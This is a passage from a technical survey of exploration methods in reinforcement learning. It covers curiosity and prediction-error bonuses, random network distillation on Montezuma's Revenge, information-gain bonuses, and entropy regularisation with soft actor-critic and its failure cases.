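Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with a curiosity bonus and no task reward, and it crossed more than 30% of the level. It could not get past a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, because it received no bonus for what lay beyond until it had jumped across. When they moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 97.5. They explain that the agent could already predict everything before a difficult obstacle, so the bonus was almost zero and further updates slowly degraded the policy.

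Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-model features, and in 70% when they used features from a random, untrained network. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall, and the remaining bricks form patterns that become harder to predict as play goes on. Losing restores the familiar full wall, so surprise and score rise together. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers create this match by leading players through new material. In some games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones.

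### Four sources of error and the noisy television

Prediction error can be large for reasons other than novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four sources:

1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random, so the inputs do not determine it.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
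4. Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Randomness also causes prediction error, which leads to the noisy-television problem, in which an agent with a forward-model bonus stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. Better modelling does not help, because even with a perfect model the expected surprisal equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

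A prediction-error bonus can change the best policy. For example, an agent might be able to flip a fair coin at every step, with the result coded as 0 or 1. The best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. With γ = 0.99, flipping forever earns a discounted bonus of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. A task reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away and ends the episode is worth 0.37. Once the other bonuses have faded, any bonus weight β above about 0.015 therefore makes flipping the coin the best policy. A potential-based curiosity bonus would leave the best policy unchanged.

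In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Agents trained on task reward alone never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television, along with an action that changed the channel, drastically slowed the curious agents, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. Inverse-model features did not prevent this, because they filter out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, and here the agent's own action changed the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares this to handing the agent a remote control, and proposes estimating how much of the prediction error is irreducible.

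### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) keeps prediction error as the bonus but changes what the network predicts. It works as follows:

1. Create a target network f with random weights, and never train it. It turns each observation into a vector of numbers.
2. Create a second network, the predictor f̂, which also turns observations into vectors of that length.
3. Each time the agent reaches a new state s′, pay it the bonus b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².
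4. Update the policy on the task reward plus the bonus.
5. Train the predictor on the observations just collected, with the average of the same squared error as its loss.

The target's vectors have no meaning and only give the predictor something to learn about each observation. A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every input would make the bonus useless, so Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had lower error on unseen images of it, which is how a novelty signal should behave.

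RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor does not have to predict anything random. The designer can also give the predictor an architecture able to represent the target, so the predictor is not too simple. The remaining error comes from having too few training examples, which the bonus is meant to detect, and from failures of training.

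A television that never shows the same image twice keeps producing observations that the predictor has not seen, so RND's bonus fades only if the predictor generalises from one image of static to the next. A novelty bonus also does not depend on whether there is anything to learn. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 binary pixels and the other half show random pixels. Even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07 on the random half. After 35,000 steps, a model trained on the experience of an agent with an RND bonus for states had an average error of 2.22 on the learnable half, compared with 2.35 for a model trained on the experience of an agent that moved at random. The standard deviation among the random agent's five runs was 0.38, so RND gave no clear advantage.

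The RND bonus is also harder to interpret than a count because its rate of decline depends on how the predictor trains, as Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*. Their variant adds random noise with variance σ² to the target's output at each visit. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n noisy outputs, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n. The bonus is the predictor's squared distance from that mean, so with ideal training it falls as 1/n on average. Imperfect training adds an error that does not depend on n alone.

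### RND on Montezuma's Revenge

RND became well known in 2018 through Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which the earlier pseudo-count agent had reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Most of Burda and colleagues' runs used 128 parallel copies of the game and processed 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. They trained the policy with PPO and kept separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. One run with a recurrent network visited all 24. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human score on the game without demonstrations or access to its internal state.

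Agents trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. The game score also rose, because the agent must collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms. But the score did not stay high, because the agent had no reason to repeat interactions that had become familiar.

The table gives mean final scores on six games with sparse rewards. The forward-model agent differed from RND only in that its network predicted the random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action.

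| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. The forward-model agent's low score in Montezuma's Revenge was a case of the noisy-television problem. The emulator repeated the previous action 25% of the time to prevent agents from memorising a sequence of moves. So near the boundary between two rooms, no model could predict which room the agent would be in next, and the agent moved back and forth between them.

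Once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, the RND bonus often led it to keep interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states remained rare in its experience because they are hard to reach safely.

RND did not solve problems that require planning over a long period. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key can be used only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To get there, the agent must save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss, so the agent rarely saved them.

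### Paying for information

Information gain rewards the agent for what an observation changes in its beliefs. The agent maintains a probability distribution over models m, each a possible set of rules for the environment. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before a transition as the bonus:

b = KL(p(m | history, a, s′) ‖ p(m | history))

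Before the agent acts, the expected value of this bonus is

H[p(s′|s,a)] − E_m H[p(s′|s,a,m)]

The first term is the entropy of the agent's forecast, which measures all of its uncertainty about the next state. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the rules. Subtracting the second from the first removes the environment's randomness and leaves only what the agent can learn.

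A few simple cases show how information gained differs from surprise. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always locked or always open. Suppose also that the agent knows one coin is fair, while another coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time.

| Action | Expected surprise, first try | Expected information, first try | Expected surprise after many tries | Expected information after many tries |
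|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the door | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the known fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flip the unknown coin | 0.88 bits | 0.15 bits | 1 bit if fair, 0.47 if biased | close to 0 |

The known coin is as surprising as the door on the first try, but flipping it never gives the agent an information bonus, because the results do not change the agent's beliefs.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain tends to zero as data accumulate, and that state values under the combined reward approach those under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true rules and that its beliefs converge on them. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment.

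Calculating information gain exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires a new belief distribution after every transition. For a neural network, this means integrating over all possible weight settings. Houthooft and colleagues instead approximate the distribution with an independent bell curve for each weight. For each transition, they estimate how far one training step on it would shift the curves, and use the KL divergence between the old and new curves as the bonus.

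They tested the information-gain bonus on three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, one of which paid nothing until a running robot had moved forward five units. Agents with the bonus reached the goal in most cases. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never did, and a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. The information-gain bonus also helped two older learning algorithms, which are prone to premature convergence, avoid a locally optimal policy on a double pendulum and on Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. On an easier pole-balancing task, the bonus was unnecessary because following the ordinary gradient already led to the best policy.

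An approximation that needs less computation trains several forward models and measures the disagreement between their forecasts. Models trained on plenty of data about a fair coin all forecast 50% heads, so there is no disagreement even though each forecast is uncertain. Caron and colleagues tested disagreement on a version of Mountain Car with random noise that was stronger at high speed and near the valley floor. As training progressed, disagreement fell towards zero, while prediction error levelled off at a higher value. They then compared disagreement with a bonus for the total entropy of the forecast, which includes the noise. The agent found a solution within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with the disagreement bonus and in 8 with the entropy bonus.

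Both agents used their models to plan 100 steps ahead. In a version of the task with constant noise, agents that did not plan and received either bonus only after acting never solved the task within 1,000 steps, so the bonus explains only part of the success.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks with matching architectures, the expected squared error of random network distillation (RND) equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Real networks have finite width, so the equality holds only approximately for them.

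Another way to avoid rewarding noise is to reward learning progress, the amount by which a model's error falls after training on new data. In 2018, Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale. *Curiosity-Critic* proposes a version that needs less computation and rewards the cumulative improvement.

### The alarm environment

An agent that maximises one of these bonuses perfectly may still fail to gather the most useful evidence. Viteri and colleagues study when this happens, using the alarm environment in which count bonuses favour an uninformative display. The agent's first action permanently commits it either to inspecting the alarm, which reveals whether it will ever ring, or to playing with the display. During play, every other observation shows a randomly chosen colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent pressed. The agent has nothing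 to learn from the display because it knows exactly how the display works. If the alarm rings, it rings after an unknown delay, and the agent can observe the ringing after either choice.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by whether the history collected under one can be used to imitate the history the other would have produced. A procedure, which may use random numbers but is not given the identity of the real world, takes the first policy's history and generates an imitation of the second's. The first policy is at least as informative as the second if, in every possible world, the imitations can match the real distribution as closely as desired, given enough time to collect data. It is strictly more informative if the second policy's history cannot be used to imitate the first's in the same way.

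Inspection is strictly more informative than play. An agent that inspected can imitate the display with random numbers and copy the alarm observations from its own history, but an agent that played cannot imitate the inspection result. However long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never ring. These two cases share the same history so far but have opposite inspection results, so any imitation must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If a policy inspects with probability p, its worst-case error is (1 − p)/2, and waiting longer does not reduce it.

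Several common bonuses nevertheless lead to play:

- A count bonus does so over long horizons, because the display is more varied.
- A surprise bonus does so for every discount factor below 1. The first observation has an expected surprisal of 2 bits under either choice, but the random colour then adds 1 bit at every other step. At γ = 0.99, these bits have a discounted total of about 50.
- Empowerment, which rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence a future observation, does so for every discount factor below 1 and for the long-run average. The buttons control the display's digit, whereas after inspection they control nothing.

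With a finite horizon or a discount factor below 1, an agent maximising information gain prefers to inspect. This assumes that the agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to no alarm, 1/4 to the earliest possible alarm, 1/8 to the next, and so on. Inspection then yields 1 bit immediately. But over unlimited time without discounting, every policy gains 2 bits in total, because an alarm that is going to ring eventually does so, and long silence makes the agent almost certain that none is coming. An agent maximising the undiscounted total can therefore skip inspection, even though no finite period of silence proves that there is no alarm.

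These results concern policies that exactly maximise an objective with no task reward. They provide little information about training and do not establish how often a real agent would fail. A learning algorithm may never find the exact maximum. It may also try inspection during training, so that its training data contain evidence that its final policy would not collect.

Other ways of measuring a change in belief can be worse than information gain. Viteri and colleagues compare four measures in a different environment, where the agent must identify four random bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The Brier measure adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the absolute measure adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger measure adds up the squared changes in the probabilities'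 square roots. Applying these definitions to the 16 equally likely worlds gives the following undiscounted totals:

| Measure | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute measures give a larger total bonus for several small changes in belief than for one large change, so an agent rewarded with them prefers the option that reveals less. With information gain and the Brier measure, the expected total bonus depends only on the beliefs at the beginning and the end, so splitting the evidence into stages does not increase it.

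Viteri and colleagues prove a general result for measures with this property. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive initial probability, a strictly more informative policy always has higher undiscounted totals of both information gain and the Brier measure. The same holds for the total gain in any continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. The theorem does not cover the alarm environment, because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays.

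They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. It takes a list of possible experiments and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in imitating them. No general algorithm can compute this score. They tested a simplified version on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds. It chose three-step policies, and they measured how well the resulting histories could imitate four-step experiments. Its worst-case error was lower than the Brier measure's in 18 problems, equal in two and higher in two. However, they designed the presentation and controls after seeing these cases, and an earlier test with criteria set in advance produced no wins over the Brier measure.

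## Entropy regularisation of the policy

Entropy regularisation adds the policy's entropy to the objective. This rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly, whereas exploration bonuses reward it for what it encounters. Concentrating on one action lowers the entropy term, so the policy does so only to the extent that the increase in reward makes up for the lost entropy.

### The maximum-entropy objective

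With entropy included at every step, the agent maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))]

The entropy coefficient α, which many papers call the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. At α = 0 the objective is the ordinary return.

The solution is easiest to derive with a single state, where the agent maximises Σ π(a)[r(a) − α log π(a)]. At the maximum, r(a) − α log π(a) must be the same for every action. If it were larger for one action than for another, moving a little probability towards that action would raise the total. Solving for the policy gives

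π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(b)/α)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Equally good actions get equal probability, and an action whose reward is α higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

With many states, the immediate reward gives way to a soft action value, which includes the entropy the agent will collect later. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, define it through a pair of equations:

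Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

For the best policy under this objective, these become

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α) and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The soft value V(s) behaves like a maximum over action values, but it also rises with the number of good actions. If α is 0.1, a state with one action worth 1 has a soft value of 1, while a state with ten such actions has a soft value of 1.23. The agent therefore prefers the state with ten actions, although both lead to the same reward.

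### Entropy in the loss and entropy as reward

Some algorithms add entropy only to the training loss. At each state in the batch, the update pushes the policy towards more even action probabilities, but the values it uses include only the task reward. Other algorithms count entropy as part of the reward at every future step, as in the equations above. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed et al., 2019) mentions the names "naive" for the loss version and "proper" for the reward version.

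The two versions can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. Door A leads to a room with one possible action, which earns 1. Door B leads to a room with ten possible actions, each of which earns 0.9. With entropy in the loss, the doors are worth 1 and 0.9, and the agent picks A 73% of the time. With entropy as reward, the second room gains 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, so door B is worth 1.13 and the agent picks it 79% of the time. Both versions make the agent's choice of door more random, but only entropy as reward also makes the agent favour rooms where it can act randomly while giving up little reward.

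### Policy entropy and state-visitation entropy

An agent with a high-entropy policy may still see little of its environment. On the long chain, even a uniformly random policy almost never gets near the reward. Conversely, an agent that always walks clockwise around a ring of ten rooms visits every room equally often, although its policy has zero entropy.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study an agent with no task reward that maximises the entropy of the states it visits:

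H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. This objective is harder to optimise directly because it is not concave in the policy: averaging two policies' action probabilities can produce a less even spread of visits than either policy achieves on average. But the entropy is concave in the distribution d itself, and their algorithm exploits this. It repeats four steps:

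1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, which is −log d(s) apart from a constant and a small smoothing term.
3. Find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on that reward.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight.

The second step gives a reward of about 0.7 to a state where the agent spends half its time and about 4.6 to one where it spends 1%, so the reward resembles a count bonus. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it until the episode ends. The number of rounds the algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and to the inverse square of the permitted error. The guarantee relies on the third step, which requires a planner that can solve the environment for any reward. Hazan and colleagues show how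 to build such a planner from samples for small, finite environments.

Mei and colleagues point out that ordinary policy entropy encourages exploration without accounting for what the agent does not yet know. It gives two actions with the same probability the same encouragement, even if the agent has tried one a million times and the other never.

### The three-action example with entropy

Entropy does help with the earlier three-action problem, where the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Under the plain policy gradient, the best action at first loses probability to the middling one. The entropy term adds the following to each action's logit gradient:

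α · π(a) · (−log π(a) − H(π))

The entropy term raises the logit gradients of actions rarer than the policy's average and lowers those of common ones. The policy's entropy is 0.39, while −log π(a) is 3.00 for the best action and 0.11 for the middling one. At α = 0.1, the logit gradients for the best, middling and worst actions change from 0.007, 0.036 and −0.043 to 0.020, 0.010 and −0.030. The best action's logit now rises fastest. Its probability increases from the first step, as it does for any α above about 0.067.

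Entropy pushes up the probability of the worst action exactly as much as that of the best one, because the two are equally rare. When α is above about 0.21, the worst action's probability also rises at the start.

The drawback of entropy regularisation is that it permanently biases the policy, because the regularised optimum is the softmax of the rewards divided by α. The table shows how the best action's log-probability changes at the start of training and the reward the policy receives after it converges.

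| α | Initial rate of change for the best action | Its final probability | Final expected reward | Shortfall | α log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.017 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | −0.006 | 0.881 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | +0.012 | 0.731 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | +0.082 | 0.571 | 0.939 | 0.061 | 0.330 |
| 1 | +0.328 | 0.440 | 0.798 | 0.202 | 1.099 |

At α = 0.1, the final policy earns 0.973 of a possible 1, up from 0.86 for the starting policy. At α = 1, it earns about 0.80, so an agent that optimised this objective perfectly would end up with a worse policy than the poor one it began with. The final and starting policies earn the same when α is about 0.63.

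The last column is a general limit on the shortfall. By definition, the regularised optimum scores at least as well on reward plus entropy as the truly optimal policy does. Any reward it gives up must therefore come back as extra entropy, and with K actions the entropy cannot exceed log K. The loss in a one-step problem is thus at most α log K. Over a discounted future, it is at most

α log K / (1 − γ)

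With three actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 11. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100. The limit grows with the number of actions, which matters for language models because their actions are the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary.

The actual loss is often much smaller. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that it shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate set by the smallest gap in value between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. In the three-action problem this gap is 0.1, and for small α the loss is about 0.1 × exp(−0.1/α). Halving α from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces it from 0.0007 to 0.000005. In longer problems α must be smaller before the exponential dominates, because the paper's bound also contains a power of 1/α. With three actions and γ = 0.99,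 the exponent of that power can be as high as 110, so the bound is weak until α is very small.

They also show that as α goes to zero, the agent approaches the policy with the most entropy among those that are optimal for the task. This holds because entropy regularisation is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. With a different reference policy, the limit is the optimal policy closest to it.

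### Faster convergence

Entropy regularisation also changes how quickly gradient ascent converges. Mei and colleagues prove that, without it, exact softmax policy gradient cannot converge faster than the 1/t rate described earlier. In a one-state problem with a learning rate of at most 1, its error eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the next best. With an entropy term, the distance to the regularised optimum shrinks exponentially in t.

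The difference arises because a regularised policy reaches its optimum at finite logits. An unregularised policy is optimal only when it takes the best action with certainty, which a softmax policy approaches as its logits go to infinity. Its gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining shortfall, so progress keeps slowing. Near the regularised optimum, the gradient shrinks only with the square root of the shortfall. For a shortfall of 0.0001, the gradient is therefore on the order of 0.01 rather than 0.0001, ignoring constants.

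The exponential rate can still be slow because it depends on the smallest probability that any action has during training, and a small α lets that probability become tiny. In the three-action problem with α = 0.1, the worst action ends with a probability of 0.00003. Even with the largest learning rate it allows, the theorem then guarantees a reduction by a factor of 2.7 only every 15,000 steps or so. The true rate may be much better, but lowering α to reduce the bias also lowers the guaranteed rate.

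Mei and colleagues suggest training with entropy first and then turning it off. For any positive α, the regularised optimum gives the best action the highest probability. If plain policy gradient starts from there, the best action's probability never falls below 1/K, so the slow escape from an inferior action cannot occur. Even the optimum at α = 1, which earns less than the original starting policy, is a much better place to begin, because the best action has a probability of 0.44, which then rises. The drawback is the length of the first stage, since their bound on it grows in proportion to exp(1/α).

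These proofs assume exact gradients and a policy stored as a table of separate parameters. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends exponential convergence to policies built from shared features. It uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The result requires further conditions on the features and holds up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values.

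### A smoother landscape

Policy optimisation can give poor results even without noisy gradient estimates, which researchers often blame. Ahmed and colleagues showed this by computing exact gradients in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always started in the top left corner, and two other corners held rewards, one larger than the other. Gradient ascent ended at the smaller reward from about 25% of random initial policies. When they added an entropy term and reduced its weight during training, gradient ascent never ended at the smaller reward.

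They then examined the objective around a policy that had settled on the smaller reward, by moving its parameters a short distance in many random directions. None of the sampled directions improved the plain objective, but many improved the objective with an entropy term. They also evaluated policies along the straight line in parameter space between this inferior solution and the optimal one. Under the plain objective, policies between the two performed worse than either. With the entropy term and some extra randomness in the policy, the objective changed smoothly along the line, and in some cases rose all the way to the optimal solution.

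To test larger problems, Ahmed and colleagues trained simulated walking robots that sampled their actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, policies with larger σ learned faster, and their final rewards were two to eight times those of policies with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best at σ = 0.1. They attribute this to curvature, which fluctuated much less during training when the policy was more random, so a single large step size worked throughout.

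In a third task, HalfCheetah, more randomness barely changed the landscape, and all values of σ led to similar final rewards. The three robots have similar mechanics, so a designer would have had no obvious way to predict which of them would benefit. The experiments varied the randomness of the policy directly rather than the weight of an entropy term, and each learning curve averages only five runs. They are good evidence that random policies can make optimisation easier, but weaker evidence about how much an entropy term achieves in large problems.

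### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best-known algorithm built on the maximum-entropy objective. It trains two kinds of network: critics, which estimate soft action values, and an actor, which is the policy. It stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it, which makes it economical with data. Haarnoja and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

1. Act in the environment and store each transition.
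2. Draw a batch of stored transitions. For each one, sample a new action a′ in the next state s′ and train both critics towards r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], using the lower of the two critics' estimates for Q.
3. Update the actor to reduce the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), which moves it towards the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α).
4. Adjust α.

The last step is needed because a good α is hard to choose by hand. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under the maximum-entropy objective it has the same effect as dividing α by 10. The rewards an agent collects also grow as it improves, so the right α may change during training.

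Haarnoja and colleagues therefore ask the designer for a target entropy H̄ instead. The agent maximises return subject to the condition that its average entropy is at least H̄, and α becomes the multiplier that enforces the condition. Each update takes a gradient step to reduce

α · (H(π) − H̄)

α rises if the policy's entropy is below the target, which increases the reward for randomness, and falls if the entropy is above the target. In the three-action problem with a target of 0.58 nats, α would first rise, since the starting policy has an entropy of only 0.39 nats, and would eventually settle at 0.1.

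For robots with continuous actions, the standard entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. Entropy here measures how widely the actions are spread, and it can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. A target of −1 per dimension corresponds to spreading actions evenly over a width of 0.37, out of a full range of 2, from −1 to 1.

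Automatic tuning does not remove the bias. In a fully observable environment some deterministic policy is optimal, so Haarnoja and colleagues expect the condition to bind, keeping the policy as random as the target requires. The condition applies to an average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in some states and random in others, but a single α weights entropy equally in all of them. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the result as holding local entropy close to one preset target in all situations, and instead constrains the entropy of whole trajectories. The version of SAC in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training, so the policy becomes less random.

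On simulated control tasks, SAC matched other algorithms on the easier problems and clearly beat them on the harder ones. Automatic tuning worked well on all of them. A real four-legged robot also learned to walk with SAC in about two hours. It trained only on flat ground but could then climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and walk down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximisation for this robustness, but they did not train the robot without the entropy term for comparison.

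### When maximum entropy misleads

Entropy regularisation's good results on standard benchmarks do not carry over to every control problem. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows why with a two-decision problem. Every action is a number between −1 and 1. In the starting state, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then choose a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

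With α = 1, however, the bad state has the higher soft value. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the soft value formula:

V(good) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

V(bad) = log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.307

After discounting by γ = 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304. The reward is 2 higher in the good state, but the agent must keep to a tenth of the action range there, which reduces its entropy by log 10 = 2.30. In the bad state all actions are equally poor, so the agent can act completely at random and receive the full entropy reward.

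An exact maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC went there more often because its actor is a single Gaussian, which training centred in the middle of the half of the action range that leads to the bad state. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy term, learned to go to the good state.

In this problem, the preference reverses when α falls below about 0.87, so a smaller coefficient would solve it. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α, some reward for the bad state creates the same trap. At α = 0.2, any bad-state reward between about 0.54 and 1 does so. The agent then loses at most 0.46, consistent with the rule that a smaller α limits the agent's possible loss. With continuous actions, though, that limit depends on how precise the good behaviour has to be. Making the safe interval ten times narrower would reduce the good state's soft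 value by another 2.3α, and the interval can be arbitrarily narrow.

Their main theorem turns this into a general construction, which they call an entropic bifurcation extension. It takes any environment with continuous actions and any state s in it, and works as follows:

1. Insert a new intermediate state between s and each state s′ that can follow it.
2. Divide the actions in the intermediate state into two intervals. Any action in one interval continues to s′, and any action in the other ends the episode with a fixed reward.
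3. Choose the widths of the intervals and the reward for ending so that the intermediate state has whatever soft value is desired.

If A₁ and A₂ are the widths, and Q₁ and Q₂ the values of continuing and ending, the intermediate state's soft value is

α log(A₁ exp(Q₁/α) + A₂ exp(Q₂/α))

A maximum-entropy policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), so the soft Q-values at a state s determine the policy there. Zhang and colleagues prove that modifying the environment can make the maximum-entropy policy at s follow any distribution over actions, without changing its behaviour in the other original states. Adding a small compensating reward for continuing also keeps the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. When they apply this construction to every state, the maximum-entropy policy performs as badly as the worst policy in the original environment, although an ordinary reward-maximising agent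 could still achieve the best possible return.

The theorem describes the policy an agent reaches after perfect optimisation, so more data or better exploration would not help. However, it concerns purpose-built environments and does not establish how often real tasks contain such traps.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on three simulated control tasks: steering a fast wheeled vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each of its four rotors, and controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot. In learning curves over five runs, SAC finished below PPO on all three tasks. SAC learned well with a simplified quadrotor in which the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed with the realistic one.

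To find the cause, they trained an additional critic on the same experience without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this plain critic gave high values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO chose one of them. The soft critic, which included the entropy term, gave higher values to steering further off the path, because the states beyond it allowed more random behaviour. In the quadrotor task, the soft critic similarly gave higher values to actions with too little upward thrust.

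SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them cannot show that entropy caused the failures. A modified SAC provides better evidence. It compares the soft and plain critics in each state and trains the actor on the plain values wherever the two differ greatly. The table gives mean final rewards and standard deviations, including those for soft Q-learning, an older maximum-entropy algorithm.

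| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC, switching by state | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,082 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, switching by state | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

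Switching improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor. SAC improved most clearly on the quadrotor, where its average penalty nearly halved and its results varied much less. On the vehicle, SAC's results varied so much between runs that the improvement is less certain. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor and on Hopper, which casts doubt on the idea that it makes manual tuning unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend switching as a practical method, because comparing the critics reliably becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions.

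The same distortion of values can also help. In one of their tasks, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. Moving towards the wall earns reward for progress, hitting it carries a penalty of 200, and reaching the goal earns 500. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall and became less random until it no longer tried the actions that led around the ends. SAC kept trying a wide range of actions and got past the wall. This detour takes a single step, unlike those in the earlier mazes, so randomness in one action is enough to find it.

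In Hopper, SAC's policy leaned the robot forward while the plain critic still rated a more stable posture higher, and the riskier posture later led to better hopping. By contrast, in Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upright and stay there, PPO's policy lost its randomness too early and never learned to hold the arm up. In both tasks, the agent could recover from a poor action and learn from it. In the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, only a narrow range of actions was safe at critical moments, and the agent could not recover from a mistake at those points.

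## Setting the weight, scale and place of an added term

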